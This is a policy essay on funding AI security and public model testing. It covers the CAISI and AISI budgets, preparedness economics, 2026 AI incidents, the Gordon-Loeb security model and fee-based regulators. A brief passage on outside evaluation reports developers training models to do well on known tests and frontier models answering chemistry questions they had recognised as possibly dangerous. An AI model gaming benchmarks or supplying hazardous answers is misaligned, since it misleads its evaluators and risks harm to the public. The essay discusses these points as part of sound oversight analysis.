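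OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought their own switch forward, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its targets of 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Gongora, whose university is developing new encryption, finds that organisations accept that they must act but then ask whether they could wait a few more years. Many of them had a published standard and a clear warning, but neither set a firm deadline.

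Waiting can be expensive when equipment lasts a long time. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the NSA's warning that anyone who buys hardware without the new protection may have to replace it. Suppose an agency replaces a tenth of its equipment every year and wants all of it to be safe by the end of 2030. It would have to replace 40% ahead of schedule if it began buying protected equipment in 2025, and 60% if it began in 2027.

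Finishing sooner would not in itself add much to the federal bill. At 4% interest, spending the $7.1 billion over five years instead of 11 would cost about $670 million more in today's money. A shortage of people and testing facilities could be a bigger problem. OMB reported in 2024 that the programme for checking whether products use encryption correctly already had more work than it could handle. If every agency and supplier now rushes to switch at once, that backlog will grow, and some of them may install the new methods badly. Paying for more testers in 2024 would have been a fairly cheap way to prepare for a rush, whatever caused it.

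## Why security budgets usually rise after a crisis

Politicians rarely win votes for preparation that most people have never heard of, such as shortening the queue for checking encryption products. After a disaster, the victims are on the news and everyone can see whether the government is helping them. A politician who expects voters to reward visible help and ignore preparation has a reason to put off preparing, even when it is the better use of money.

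### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra, who estimated that a dollar of disaster preparedness saves about $15, also tested whether American voters reward such spending. They compared county results for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending in the three years before each election, to see whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose. They adjusted for nationwide swings and the party's previous result.

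The incumbent president's party won more votes when relief spending rose. An increase in relief from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share. Nationally, about $27,000 of extra relief was associated with one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Federal budgets were consistent with these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

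Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness spending. Voters did not reward even projects that began and ended within one presidential term, which suggests the problem is not that slow projects outlast the president who started them. Larger projects won no more votes than small ones. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, and not when it paid for clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would reward preparedness that paid them directly. Either way, an AI testing centre would probably win few votes, because it pays hardly any voters directly.

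People do say they want prevention. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% would put prevention before relief, while 20% preferred the reverse. They also asked about a governor who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. Voters approved nine out of 11 real state referendums on disaster prevention, close to the usual approval rate.

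Both studies can be right, because the survey respondents knew what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know what their government spends on flood control. Politicians may not try to tell them, either. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation. There is weak evidence that publicizing preparedness wins votes. In the late 1990s the disaster agency FEMA gave 57 communities grants for local preparedness projects that involved residents and businesses. Relative to 1996, the president's party did about 1.9 points better in those counties in 2000 than elsewhere, though the counties may have differed in other ways.

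Voters who do not reward prevention might also be behaving sensibly. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models fully rational voters who do not know politicians' motives. These voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention, but they re-elect them anyway and would punish them for spending more.

An invented example shows how voters' distrust of politicians who propose prevention programmes can be rational. Suppose 80% of politicians are honest and propose an expensive prevention programme only when it is needed, which is one time in ten. The other 20% always propose one, because their friends will get the contracts. Out of 100 politicians, 8 honest ones and 20 dishonest ones would propose a programme. A voter who cannot judge the programme should therefore put the chance that its sponsor is dishonest at 20 in 28, or 71%.

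Gilens and colleagues found little sign of this attitude towards disasters. Their respondents did not think the risk of corruption was a compelling reason to prefer relief. But the researchers defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which more or less assumes that it works. That assumption is safer for a flood wall than for a test of AI models, since experts cannot yet say how much testing is enough. A voter could reasonably want some evidence before paying for a much larger programme.

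### Panic and neglect in health security

Governments spend heavily when an outbreak frightens people, then lose interest when it ends, a cycle public health experts call "panic and neglect". Less than three years before Covid-19, the World Bank's *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) warned that investment in pandemic preparedness was "woefully inadequate". *Responding to Pandemic Risk* attributes the cycle to tight budgets, underestimated risks, weak incentives to pay for global public goods, and the difficulty of preparing for a hypothetical threat.

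American spending since 2001 fits the pattern fairly well. The 11 September attacks and the anthrax deaths soon afterwards moved preparedness "to center stage", according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, and Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 almost unanimously. Federal funding for state and local health preparedness started at $940 million in fiscal 2002. Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) Cooperative Agreement* (2026) puts the figure for fiscal 2026 at $735 million, less than half the original sum after inflation. Funding for a similar hospital programme reached $515 million in fiscal 2003 but was only $240 million in fiscal 2024, according to GAO.

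Emergency money does not make up for these cuts. Trust for America's Health, which campaigns for a budget of $1 billion, warns that many states face "funding cliffs" as temporary grants expire. A health department can buy equipment with a one-year grant, but it will struggle to keep trained staff. The neglect was only partial, though, because the grant programme that began after the 2001 attacks still exists more than two decades later.

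Outbreaks also affect what Congress writes into law. The H1N1 flu pandemic mainly affected children, and when Congress renewed the main preparedness law in 2013, it added several provisions for them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act*. The next renewal, in 2019, followed outbreaks of Ebola and Zika. Congress has to renew this law periodically, so the timing of the renewals is weak evidence that outbreaks prompted them, but the provisions for children are hard to explain without the pandemic.

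International funding fits the pattern less well. *Follow the money* counts more than $165 billion paid out for health capacity and preparedness from 2016 to 2022 and finds that most categories were fairly stable. The main exception was immunisation, which rose from 15% of the total in 2021 to 40% in 2022. These figures end too early to show any neglect after Covid-19. The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) reports that development assistance has since fallen to levels last seen in 2009.

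### The incidents of 2026

For AI, the first case came in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Mythos. The model's hacking ability alarmed officials, although nobody had used it to cause a disaster. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*. IFP describes a hastily assembled White House task force and notes that CISA, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks later. The government had more than a year's warning that models were approaching this level of hacking ability.

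President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, about eight weeks after the preview. He had scrapped an earlier version after industry objected, CIO Dive reports. The order asks agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. It doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The order also tells the government's personnel office to widen hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists within 60 days, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).

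CAISI benefited much less from the alarm. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) points out that the order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing models since the Biden administration. A president cannot appropriate money by executive order, and the $27 million request for CAISI predated Mythos and was still pending in Congress in late November.

The order creates a clearinghouse through which agencies and companies will coordinate software repairs. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that this mirrors a recommendation in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Officials already had the idea, and Mythos probably made them act on it sooner.

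OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on a Tuesday in July. The next day, Representative Obernolte told a House hearing that the attack underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission", FedScoop reports. The president's science adviser agreed that CAISI could use more resources. House committees normally have to announce hearings a week ahead, so this one was almost certainly scheduled before the disclosure. The committee had approved the CAISI bill the month before, when Obernolte offered and withdrew his amendment for a larger sum. The attack gave him a better argument for money he already wanted, but it produced no funding that week.

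The break-in at Australia's health statistics website became public in September. The Straits Times mentions it as background to Britain's later spending plans, but reports no new Australian money or law. One reason a government might not respond with spending is that the incident began at a foreign company, where the government's own testers may have no access.

The October events came closest together. The PHP shutdowns happened on 22 October. Britain announced its AI security package on 23 October, according to Hürriyet Daily News, or 24 October, according to The Straits Times. The full budget followed on 28 October.

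One or two days is too short to design a biosecurity laboratory or agree on a multi-year increase for AISI. Chancellors normally give Britain's independent fiscal forecaster at least ten weeks' notice of a budget, so the date had probably been fixed by mid-August. The government had also given AISI £240 million in 2025, before any of these incidents. The PHP flaws can hardly have caused most of the package, though they may have made its announcement more newsworthy. The incidents of the spring and summer could have influenced the package, since the Treasury had time to react.

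Incidents were also so frequent that many announcements would have followed one by chance. On nearly half the days between the Mythos preview and the British budget, one of these four events had occurred in the previous 30 days. The sequence is good evidence that alarming news quickly leads to meetings, and in the American case to an executive order, but much weaker evidence that the news led to larger budgets. Comparing drafts of the British package from before and after each incident would be a far better test of that.

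### The cost of spending in a panic

Governments that wait for a crisis can spend badly as well as late. Four months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill. *Giants on Clay Feet* reports that $1.1 billion of this was for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Public laboratories bought better equipment, hired staff and arranged to be available around the clock. Most of these improvements would also help against natural diseases, but the surge in laboratory spending was brief.

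Counterterrorism also seems to have drawn money away from preparing for other dangers. Healy and Malhotra calculate that federal spending on natural disaster preparedness fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election, excluding grants to fire departments, which were mostly related to terrorism. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, though more preparedness money might not have gone to that city.

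In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the best-known audit of homeland security spending, the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart estimate that domestic homeland security cost more than $1 trillion extra in the decade after the September 11 attacks. By the end of the decade, the extra cost was about $75 billion a year.

Mueller and Stewart then asked how many attacks there would have to be for the extra spending to be worthwhile. They assumed that the extra measures removed 45% of the risk, which they considered generous. For each attack that would otherwise have succeeded and done $100 million of damage, such as a car bomb in Times Square, the measures would then save $45 million on average. To justify $75 billion a year, there would have to be 1,667 such attacks a year, or more than four a day.

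The main objection is that the spending was meant to prevent much larger attacks. By the same formula, preventing just one $200 billion attack every 14 months would justify the spending. For a nuclear attack that would do $5 trillion of damage, a 1 in 30 chance each year would be enough. As with Y2K, a lack of attacks may mean that the precautions worked. The damage estimates may also be too low, because fear and the political reaction to an attack are hard to measure. These are fair points, but most experts expected far fewer than one attack on the scale of 11 September every 14 months.

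Security spending that is poor value overall can still include very good purchases. In a 2008 study of aviation security, Stewart and Mueller estimated that stronger cockpit doors cost about $800,000 per life saved, while air marshals cost about $180 million. If a life is valued at $10 million, only the doors were worth the money. A government that had compared the two before 2001 could have bought the doors first.

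The same test would be a useful check on an AI budget written after a scare. Suppose a government added $75 billion a year and removed 45% of the risk from AI incidents that do $10 billion of damage each. The spending would break even if about 17 such incidents a year would have happened without it.

### Preparing for the next chance to act

Crises will probably keep attracting political attention, so governments should have good plans ready for them. In January 2005, experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Later that year, Hurricane Katrina showed how much damage a failed levee could do, and in 2006 California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control.

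The chance to raise security budgets after a crisis may not last long. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The surveys counted answers differently, and some repairs had been finished by then, but such a large fall suggests that people had become much less interested in flood protection.

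Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends preparing "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can adopt quickly after an AI crisis. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an international deal to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. An American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to agree. An AI draft would need a settled purpose and settled main obligations, with optional parts that governments could adapt to the crisis. Chatham House accepts that even a good draft is useless without political will at the time.

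Budgets can be prepared in the same way. IFP's estimate for an equipped CAISI already lists tasks with prices, so Congress could fund it after an incident without first arguing over what to buy. The clearinghouse in the June order suggests that officials in a hurry will use a plan that already exists. They may also use a bad plan, because an agency can present an old wish list as a response to the latest emergency. Auditors should therefore check the costs and likely benefits of these plans before a crisis.

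A standing emergency fund would save the time a legislature needs to approve new money. *Financing the Pandemic Cycle* (Fan, Kim and colleagues, 2024) calls for a rapid-response fund for pandemics. In the United States, IFP suggests that the Commerce Department's existing fund for one-off expenses could pay for surge capacity at CAISI. Such a fund would work best alongside standby contracts and a reserve of vetted experts, since money alone cannot shorten the wait for specialists.

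Governments could also release money when AI reaches a certain level of ability, without waiting for harm. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance, subject to judicial limits. A legislature could apply the same idea to budgets. It could approve $50 million now but let CAISI spend it only after testers find that a model can, for example, break into a well-defended network without human help.

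The June order already provides part of what this would require. It asks agencies to develop classified tests of hacking ability and makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Congress could tie funding to that decision. An independent auditor with clearance should confirm the result, because the public could not check a classified result and an agency should not be able to trigger an increase in its own budget.

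Some false alarms would be acceptable. Suppose the $50 million brings defences forward by a year, which is worth $200 million when the danger is real. The trigger would pay for itself if at least one alarm in four was genuine.

The trigger for releasing the money would also have to come early enough to prepare for the attack. If specialists take a year to hire and security-clear, money released when a model can already carry out the attack will pay for staff who arrive a year late. The trigger should therefore be an ability that models reach well before the dangerous one, such as finding the flaws in a network before they can exploit them. Testers would have to keep checking that the early ability still gives enough warning, because the gap between the two abilities could shrink from years to weeks.

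## What changes when private companies own the technology

Releasing money when a model reaches a certain ability works only if public testers can examine the model in time, and the company that owns a frontier model largely decides whether they can. Governments had more control over some earlier technologies at the start. The United States developed the atomic bomb in its own laboratories, such as Los Alamos, and the early internet grew out of research by DARPA, a Pentagon agency. CNAS points out that private companies have led AI since the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's models. They own almost 94% of American computing power for AI.

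State control did not guarantee security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the designers of the early internet left security out of its protocols. But officials could inspect the work and order changes. Because the state paid for everything, they also never had to work out which precautions a private owner would have paid for without public money.

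Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of what this means for governments in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*. They saw no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' money, staff and knowledge in the foreseeable future. They wanted governments to build enough capacity to judge the worst dangers, and companies to do most of the remaining work under a public-private partnership. A year later, CNAS called the risks of AI "a public problem in private hands" because the government has the duty to protect the country while the companies have most of the technical expertise.

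### Why companies spend too little on security

Much of the harm from poor security at an AI company falls on people outside it. Brundage adds in *Why Security Comes First* that a company with poor security may never notice a theft, and that the public may never hear about a theft the company does notice. A company that does much more on security than its rivals also risks falling behind them.

The standard model of how much a company should spend comes from Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, who published it in 2002. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains it with a worked example. A company has a chance *v* of a breach that would cost it *L*, so its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* on security lowers the chance to s(z, v), and each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company's net gain is

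(v − s(z, v)) × L − z

The company should stop spending on security when another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar. For two broad families of the function *s*, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best amount to spend is never more than *vL* divided by 2.718, or about 37% of the expected loss.

Suppose a breach would cost a company $100 million and has a 20% chance of happening, so the expected loss is $20 million. Suppose also that spending *z* million dollars on security divides that chance by 1 + *z*. The first million then cuts the expected loss by $10 million, the second by $3.3 million and the fourth by only $1 million. The company does best to spend about $3.5 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to 4.5%.

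The company makes the same choice however much other people stand to lose. The table shows what would be best for society as the loss to others grows while the company's own loss stays at $100 million. The last column is the net cost to society of the company spending too little.

| Share of the loss that falls on others | Total loss from a breach | Company spends | Best for society | Cost of the gap |
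|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $3.5 million | $3.5 million | None |
| Half | $200 million | $3.5 million | $5.3 million | $0.8 million |
| 90% | $1 billion | $3.5 million | $13.1 million | $21 million |
| 99% | $10 billion | $3.5 million | $43.7 million | $362 million |

The company's choice is nearly good enough when half the loss falls on others, but very bad when 99% does. Even so, the best amount of spending grows much more slowly than the harm, because returns diminish. In the last row, the total loss is 100 times the company's own, but the best spending is only about 13 times what the company chooses. A government that multiplied a company's security budget by the ratio of the total loss to the company's own would waste a lot of money.

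The 37% ceiling depends on steadily diminishing returns to security spending. If $9 million bought complete protection against an expected loss of $10 million, and any smaller sum bought none, a company should spend $9 million, or 90% of the expected loss. Protecting model weights from a foreign state may be closer to this all-or-nothing case, since a thief needs to succeed only once.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the best amount to spend does not always rise with vulnerability. When protection is very difficult, a company may do better to spend its money elsewhere. Shortly before January 2025, Brundage reported that independent experts thought frontier AI companies were years away from resisting well-resourced attacks by states such as China and Russia, even if they tried hard. A company might reasonably respond by keeping out ordinary criminals and accepting the risk from states. The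 company's interest and society's are likely to differ most over that risk, because the public would bear most of the harm from a theft by a hostile state.

### When companies also choose how much AI to use

Gordon and Loeb treat the initial danger as given. In Choi's model (*The Security Cost of Intelligence*, 2026), a company chooses how widely to use AI as well as how much to spend on security. The model covers companies that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, not the companies that develop it.

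Using more AI raises productivity but gives attackers more ways in. More capable AI makes a break-in more harmful, because companies often give a capable system access to more data and more authority to act. If a company uses α units of AI and buys *d* units of security, the chance of a break-in is α / (α + *d*). A break-in causes damage of λ × α × θ, where θ is the AI's capability and λ measures how costly breaches are in that industry. When λθ is above 1, the company does best to buy √(λθ) − 1 units of security for each unit of AI.

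Choi then adds harm to outsiders. The table shows the results, scaled so that a company facing no cyber risk would choose 4. In the last column, a regulator limits the company's AI use but lets the company decide its own security spending.

| Industry | Harm to others per $1 of the company's own loss | AI use the company chooses | AI use best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | $0.30 | 2.62 | 2.26 |
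| Industrial | $0.50 | 1.98 | 1.22 |
| Financial services | $1.00 | 1.84 | 0.26 |
| Healthcare | $1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |

These figures are illustrative. Choi set λ by comparing each industry's average breach cost with the global average, and assumed the amounts of harm to others. A result of zero for healthcare is therefore no reason to ban AI in hospitals.

The direction of the results is more useful. Companies in the model use too much AI and protect it too little. If the regulator could also set a bank's security spending, Choi's formulas put the best level of AI use at 0.53, with about twice as much security per unit of AI as the bank would choose. The bank's total security spending would still fall from 1.07 to 0.65, because it would use much less AI. A security subsidy would not produce that outcome, because making AI cheaper to protect would encourage the bank to use more of it.

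Some survey evidence suggests that companies take too little care. Choi cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and only 22% applied access controls consistently. IBM found that 97% of organisations reporting an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls for AI. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it does not show how many organisations without an incident also lacked them.

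### Reputation, customers and lawsuits

Even without a regulator, the bank in Choi's model cuts its use of AI from 4 to 1.84 to protect itself. Real companies also spend a good deal on security. *Is Cybersecurity a Public Good*, which uses the financial industry as a case study, argues that companies would not devote so much money and staff to it if they gained little. The Mercatus Center (2012), a free-market research group at George Mason University, adds that a cost to others need not mean the market has failed, because companies often must consider such costs. A bank that loses its customers' data, for example, can expect some of them to leave and others to sue.

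*Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* reports a survey that supports part of this argument. Companies invested in security because they were concerned about a large loss from a breach and because they treated security as part of the controls over their financial reporting. Both are reasons to protect the company itself, though, and the paper still describes a "strong tendency" for private companies to underinvest.

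AI companies respond to similar pressures. By late 2025 the five leading American developers had published plans for managing dangerous abilities, according to CNAS, and OpenAI and Anthropic had put stronger biological safeguards on their newest systems. These measures were voluntary and cost money. But Google, which had promised in 2024 to report publicly on what its systems could do, published its first brief report on Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model in 2025. A fuller safety evaluation took more than a month. Sixty British parliamentarians were among those who criticized Google. The criticism may have hurt its reputation, but people had been using the model for weeks by then.

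Companies sometimes want public oversight because it helps them win trust. CNAS notes that early airlines sought federal safety rules to persuade people that flying was safe. OpenAI has similarly asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. Such support from companies makes a public testing budget easier to pass, but a company that wants an official check on its products may not want a strict one.

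Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the possible damage is very large. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $5 trillion of harm, so it has no financial reason to prevent the last $4.5 trillion. Victims also need evidence of what went wrong. Zelikow and colleagues think public testing could help. If an official institute found that a model's catastrophic risks far outweighed its usefulness, the maker would face liability large enough to bankrupt even the biggest company. Public testing could therefore make companies spend more of their own money on safety, if the institute publishes its findings.

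Companies sometimes spend more on security than is good for society. If attackers move on to weaker targets, each company has a reason to outspend the others, and the number of break-ins stays the same. Public money would be better spent on catching the attackers or repairing software that every company uses.

### Paying for independent information

American safety officials can buy the cars they crash-test without the carmaker's permission. Testers can also buy access to an AI model once it is released, but by then criminals can buy it too. To test a model before release, or without its safeguards, a government needs the company's cooperation or a law requiring the company to cooperate.

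CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the American government can see less of frontier AI development than it could of earlier technologies that it funded. Zelikow and colleagues argue that companies should not be left to judge their own test results, but they also don't think public institutes should repeat every expensive test. The institutes need to be able to judge whether the companies did the testing properly.

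That kind of checking can be fairly cheap. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests and a tenth of the results are wrong. An institute that repeated 50 randomly chosen tests would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one wrong result. This works only if the institute can choose the tests itself and has the same access to the model as the company had. Repeating tests would also miss dangers that the company had not designed a test for.

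Outside evaluators' access to a company's systems matters more when they are testing AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake in the process, so testers have to read the full record of its steps. AI companies can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*. Companies that want to hide problems have the most reason to do either.

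Governments also need tests that the companies have never seen, because developers can train models to do well on widely distributed ones. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, which CAISI and the company Scale AI developed. Its 600 chemistry questions could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The frontier models tested, about 30 in all, usually answered even when they had recognised that a question might be dangerous. A developer that paid for such a test would have known the questions.

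Other work has no commercial buyer. Zelikow and colleagues want governments to find out what an enemy could do with frontier AI, including by training models, under strict security, to cause harm. Companies are unlikely to profit from this work and lack the secret intelligence to do it well. For similar reasons, the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since early 2024. Public money for such testing replaces very little private spending.

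Relying on companies also gives the government an interest in their success. Zelikow and colleagues accept this and want the companies to flourish, because governments will need their models for defence. But an official who depends on a company's model to defend the country might hesitate to publish a report that damages the company. The testing institute therefore needs some independence from the departments that buy the models.

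### CAISI's limited authority

CAISI illustrates how little a testing budget can achieve without authority or political support. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the centre has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. But AI companies and the rest of the federal government have no legal duty to act on its findings.

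In 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer attributes the outcome mainly to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also played only a minor part in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

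The government had enough power to block a leading company's product. Zelikow and colleagues point out that the Defense Production Act, an American law on industry and national defence, also gives the president broad authority to demand information from companies and priority use of their hardware. But the government had no routine for linking these powers to technical evidence. Without one, officials may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one, even if the tests are good.

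Political support for CAISI was weak throughout the year. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Burns's replacement resigned after a few months, and by November the centre still had no permanent leader. The administration had also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

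In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reports a concern that political appointees could change or tone down the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for the loss if outsiders could no longer trust the results.

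In his June 2026 executive order, President Trump disclaimed any authority to create a licensing or approval system for AI models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", without saying how officials would check it.

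The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises another part of the order. The NSA's director both sets the standard for "covered frontier models" and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. They already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Using them would take some extra time and money, but much less than building a new institution.

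A government institute does not always need legal powers to influence AI companies. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), like its US counterpart CAISI, cannot order companies to do anything. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic have credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in their recent models, in documents that list none found by CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute works closely with Britain's cybersecurity agency. Money probably explains part of the difference, since AISI has several times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of money from that of political backing.

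The right budget for CAISI depends partly on how often companies and officials act on its findings. In the earlier example, an $84 million CAISI prevented an average of $200 million of damage a year. If it prevents that damage only when a company or an official acts, they must do so at least 42% of the time for the centre to be worth its cost. Raising that share from 30% to 60% would prevent another $60 million of damage a year, and might take a change in the law rather than a larger budget.

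Congress has some proposals of this kind. Representative Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law would make it harder for a hostile administration to sideline the centre. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have CAISI license independent auditors and require frontier companies to use one, though the companies would not have to follow the auditors' advice.

### Slow budgets and lower pay

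American agencies normally begin planning a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year starts, while AI companies release new models far more often. CAISI's request for fiscal 2027 came before OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By late November 2026, the funding was still not settled, and OpenAI had since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2.

CNAS reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks that take people about five minutes. Two and a half years later, GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people more than two hours. At that pace, the length of the tasks a model can complete grows about sevenfold in the 18 months between planning a budget and the start of the fiscal year. A budget that names particular tests is likely to be out of date before the money is available.

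Congressional procedure can also limit public funding. Transformer reports that a House rule stopped members from raising CAISI's authorised funding above the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee. Two incidents in one summer would not have automatically changed that ceiling.

Governments can move faster if they want to. Britain and the United States set up their testing institutes within about a year of the first alarm over modern chatbots. Zelikow and colleagues call the institutes "brilliantly improvised" and recommend longer contracts that don't depend on annual appropriations for work that needs expensive equipment. Such contracts could leave a government stuck with the wrong supplier for years, though a long contract for access to whichever models are newest would carry less of this risk than one for a fixed set of tests.

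Pay is a more persistent problem. Zelikow and colleagues note that AI companies can outbid one another for scarce experts. If companies paid $600,000 to specialists who would earn IFP's assumed $195,200 at CAISI, matching that salary for the 150 specialists at an equipped CAISI would add $61 million a year in salaries alone, nearly three-quarters of its planned budget.

Both CAISI and AISI have nevertheless hired excellent specialists, who must therefore care about more than pay. Some want to work in the public interest, or to see several companies' models instead of one. But an institute is less attractive to them if it cannot publish its work and keeps losing its director. The Associated Press reports that people have been leaving CAISI. Stable leadership and permission to publish would cost far less than matching industry salaries, and might keep as many people.

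### What public money should buy

Private ownership strengthens the case for some public spending. A government needs its own testers if it cannot see inside a company, and its own specialists on call if it cannot order the company's engineers to help in an emergency. The case is also strong for research that is a public good. CSET suggests that public research agencies fund work on better ways to protect models while many customers are using them, and publish the methods so that every developer can adopt them.

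The case for public spending is weaker for security that companies would buy anyway. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the company spends $3.5 million of its own money. If the government gave it $3 million for security, the company could cut its own spending to $0.5 million, keep the $3 million it saved as profit, and be no more secure than before.

A larger grant would improve security, but by less than its size suggests. When 90% of the harm falls on others, the best total spending on security is $13.1 million. A grant of that size would bring spending to that level, but $3.5 million of it would only replace the company's own spending. Real companies may not cut back so precisely, because they cannot calculate the best amount and may have to satisfy customers or insurers. Still, frontier AI companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their models from ordinary thieves, so a general security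 subsidy would probably replace a good deal of private spending.

Public testing can also displace private effort. If a company expects a government institute to find its mistakes for free, it may do fewer tests itself. The institute can limit this by checking the company's tests, concentrating on work the company could not or would not do, and publishing serious failures, which gives the company a reason to look for flaws first.

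If a government wants a company to do more than its own interest justifies, such as protecting model weights from foreign states, it could pay only for the additional protection. In the example above, that would cost $9.6 million instead of $13.1 million. However, it is difficult to decide what the company would have spent without help. If the government uses last year's spending as the baseline, a company that expects the scheme has a reason to spend less this year.

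## Who should pay: taxpayers, AI companies or their customers

A government that wants AI companies to protect their models better can order them to pay for the protection themselves, charge them for public testing, tax their computers or make them buy insurance. Companies can pass some of these costs on to customers. A tax on each chip or query would probably raise prices, because it makes every extra customer more expensive to serve. More of a fixed annual fee would come out of profits, since the fee stays the same however many customers a company has.

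### General taxation

Taxes are the obvious way to pay for published research that anyone can use, because no company has much reason to fund it alone. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 for researchers anywhere in the world. The cost per person can be tiny. The equipped CAISI, for example, would cost about 25 cents a year per American.

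Taxes are also a good way to pay for emergency staff. If fees from AI companies funded them, an accident that bankrupted one of the companies would cut the budget just when the staff had the most work to do.

One drawback of general taxation is the slow budget cycle. Another is that a company that releases a riskier model pays no more tax than before, so taxation can pay for precautions but gives companies no reason to reduce the need for them.

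### Fees from the companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gets most of its money from the companies it regulates. A 2019 law requires it to recover nearly all of its budget through fees, except for certain activities, and fees have covered more than four-fifths of the total in recent years. The excluded activities include some international work and writing rules for advanced reactors, both of which do little for the owners of existing plants.

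The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States, gets nearly half of its budget from fees. For its work on human drugs, the share is about two-thirds. Congress introduced the drug fees in 1992, after years of complaints about slow reviews, and reviews then became much faster. A company now pays more than $4 million to submit a typical new drug, and the FDA commits to deadlines in return.

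The FDA's reliance on drug company fees worries people who think a regulator should not depend on the firms it judges. The law behind the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. If Congress let the fees lapse, the agency would have to lay off many of its reviewers. That gives it a reason to keep the companies satisfied, even if no official ever favours a particular company. The deadlines in the performance goals can help patients waiting for a good drug, but they also press reviewers to finish when they still have doubts.

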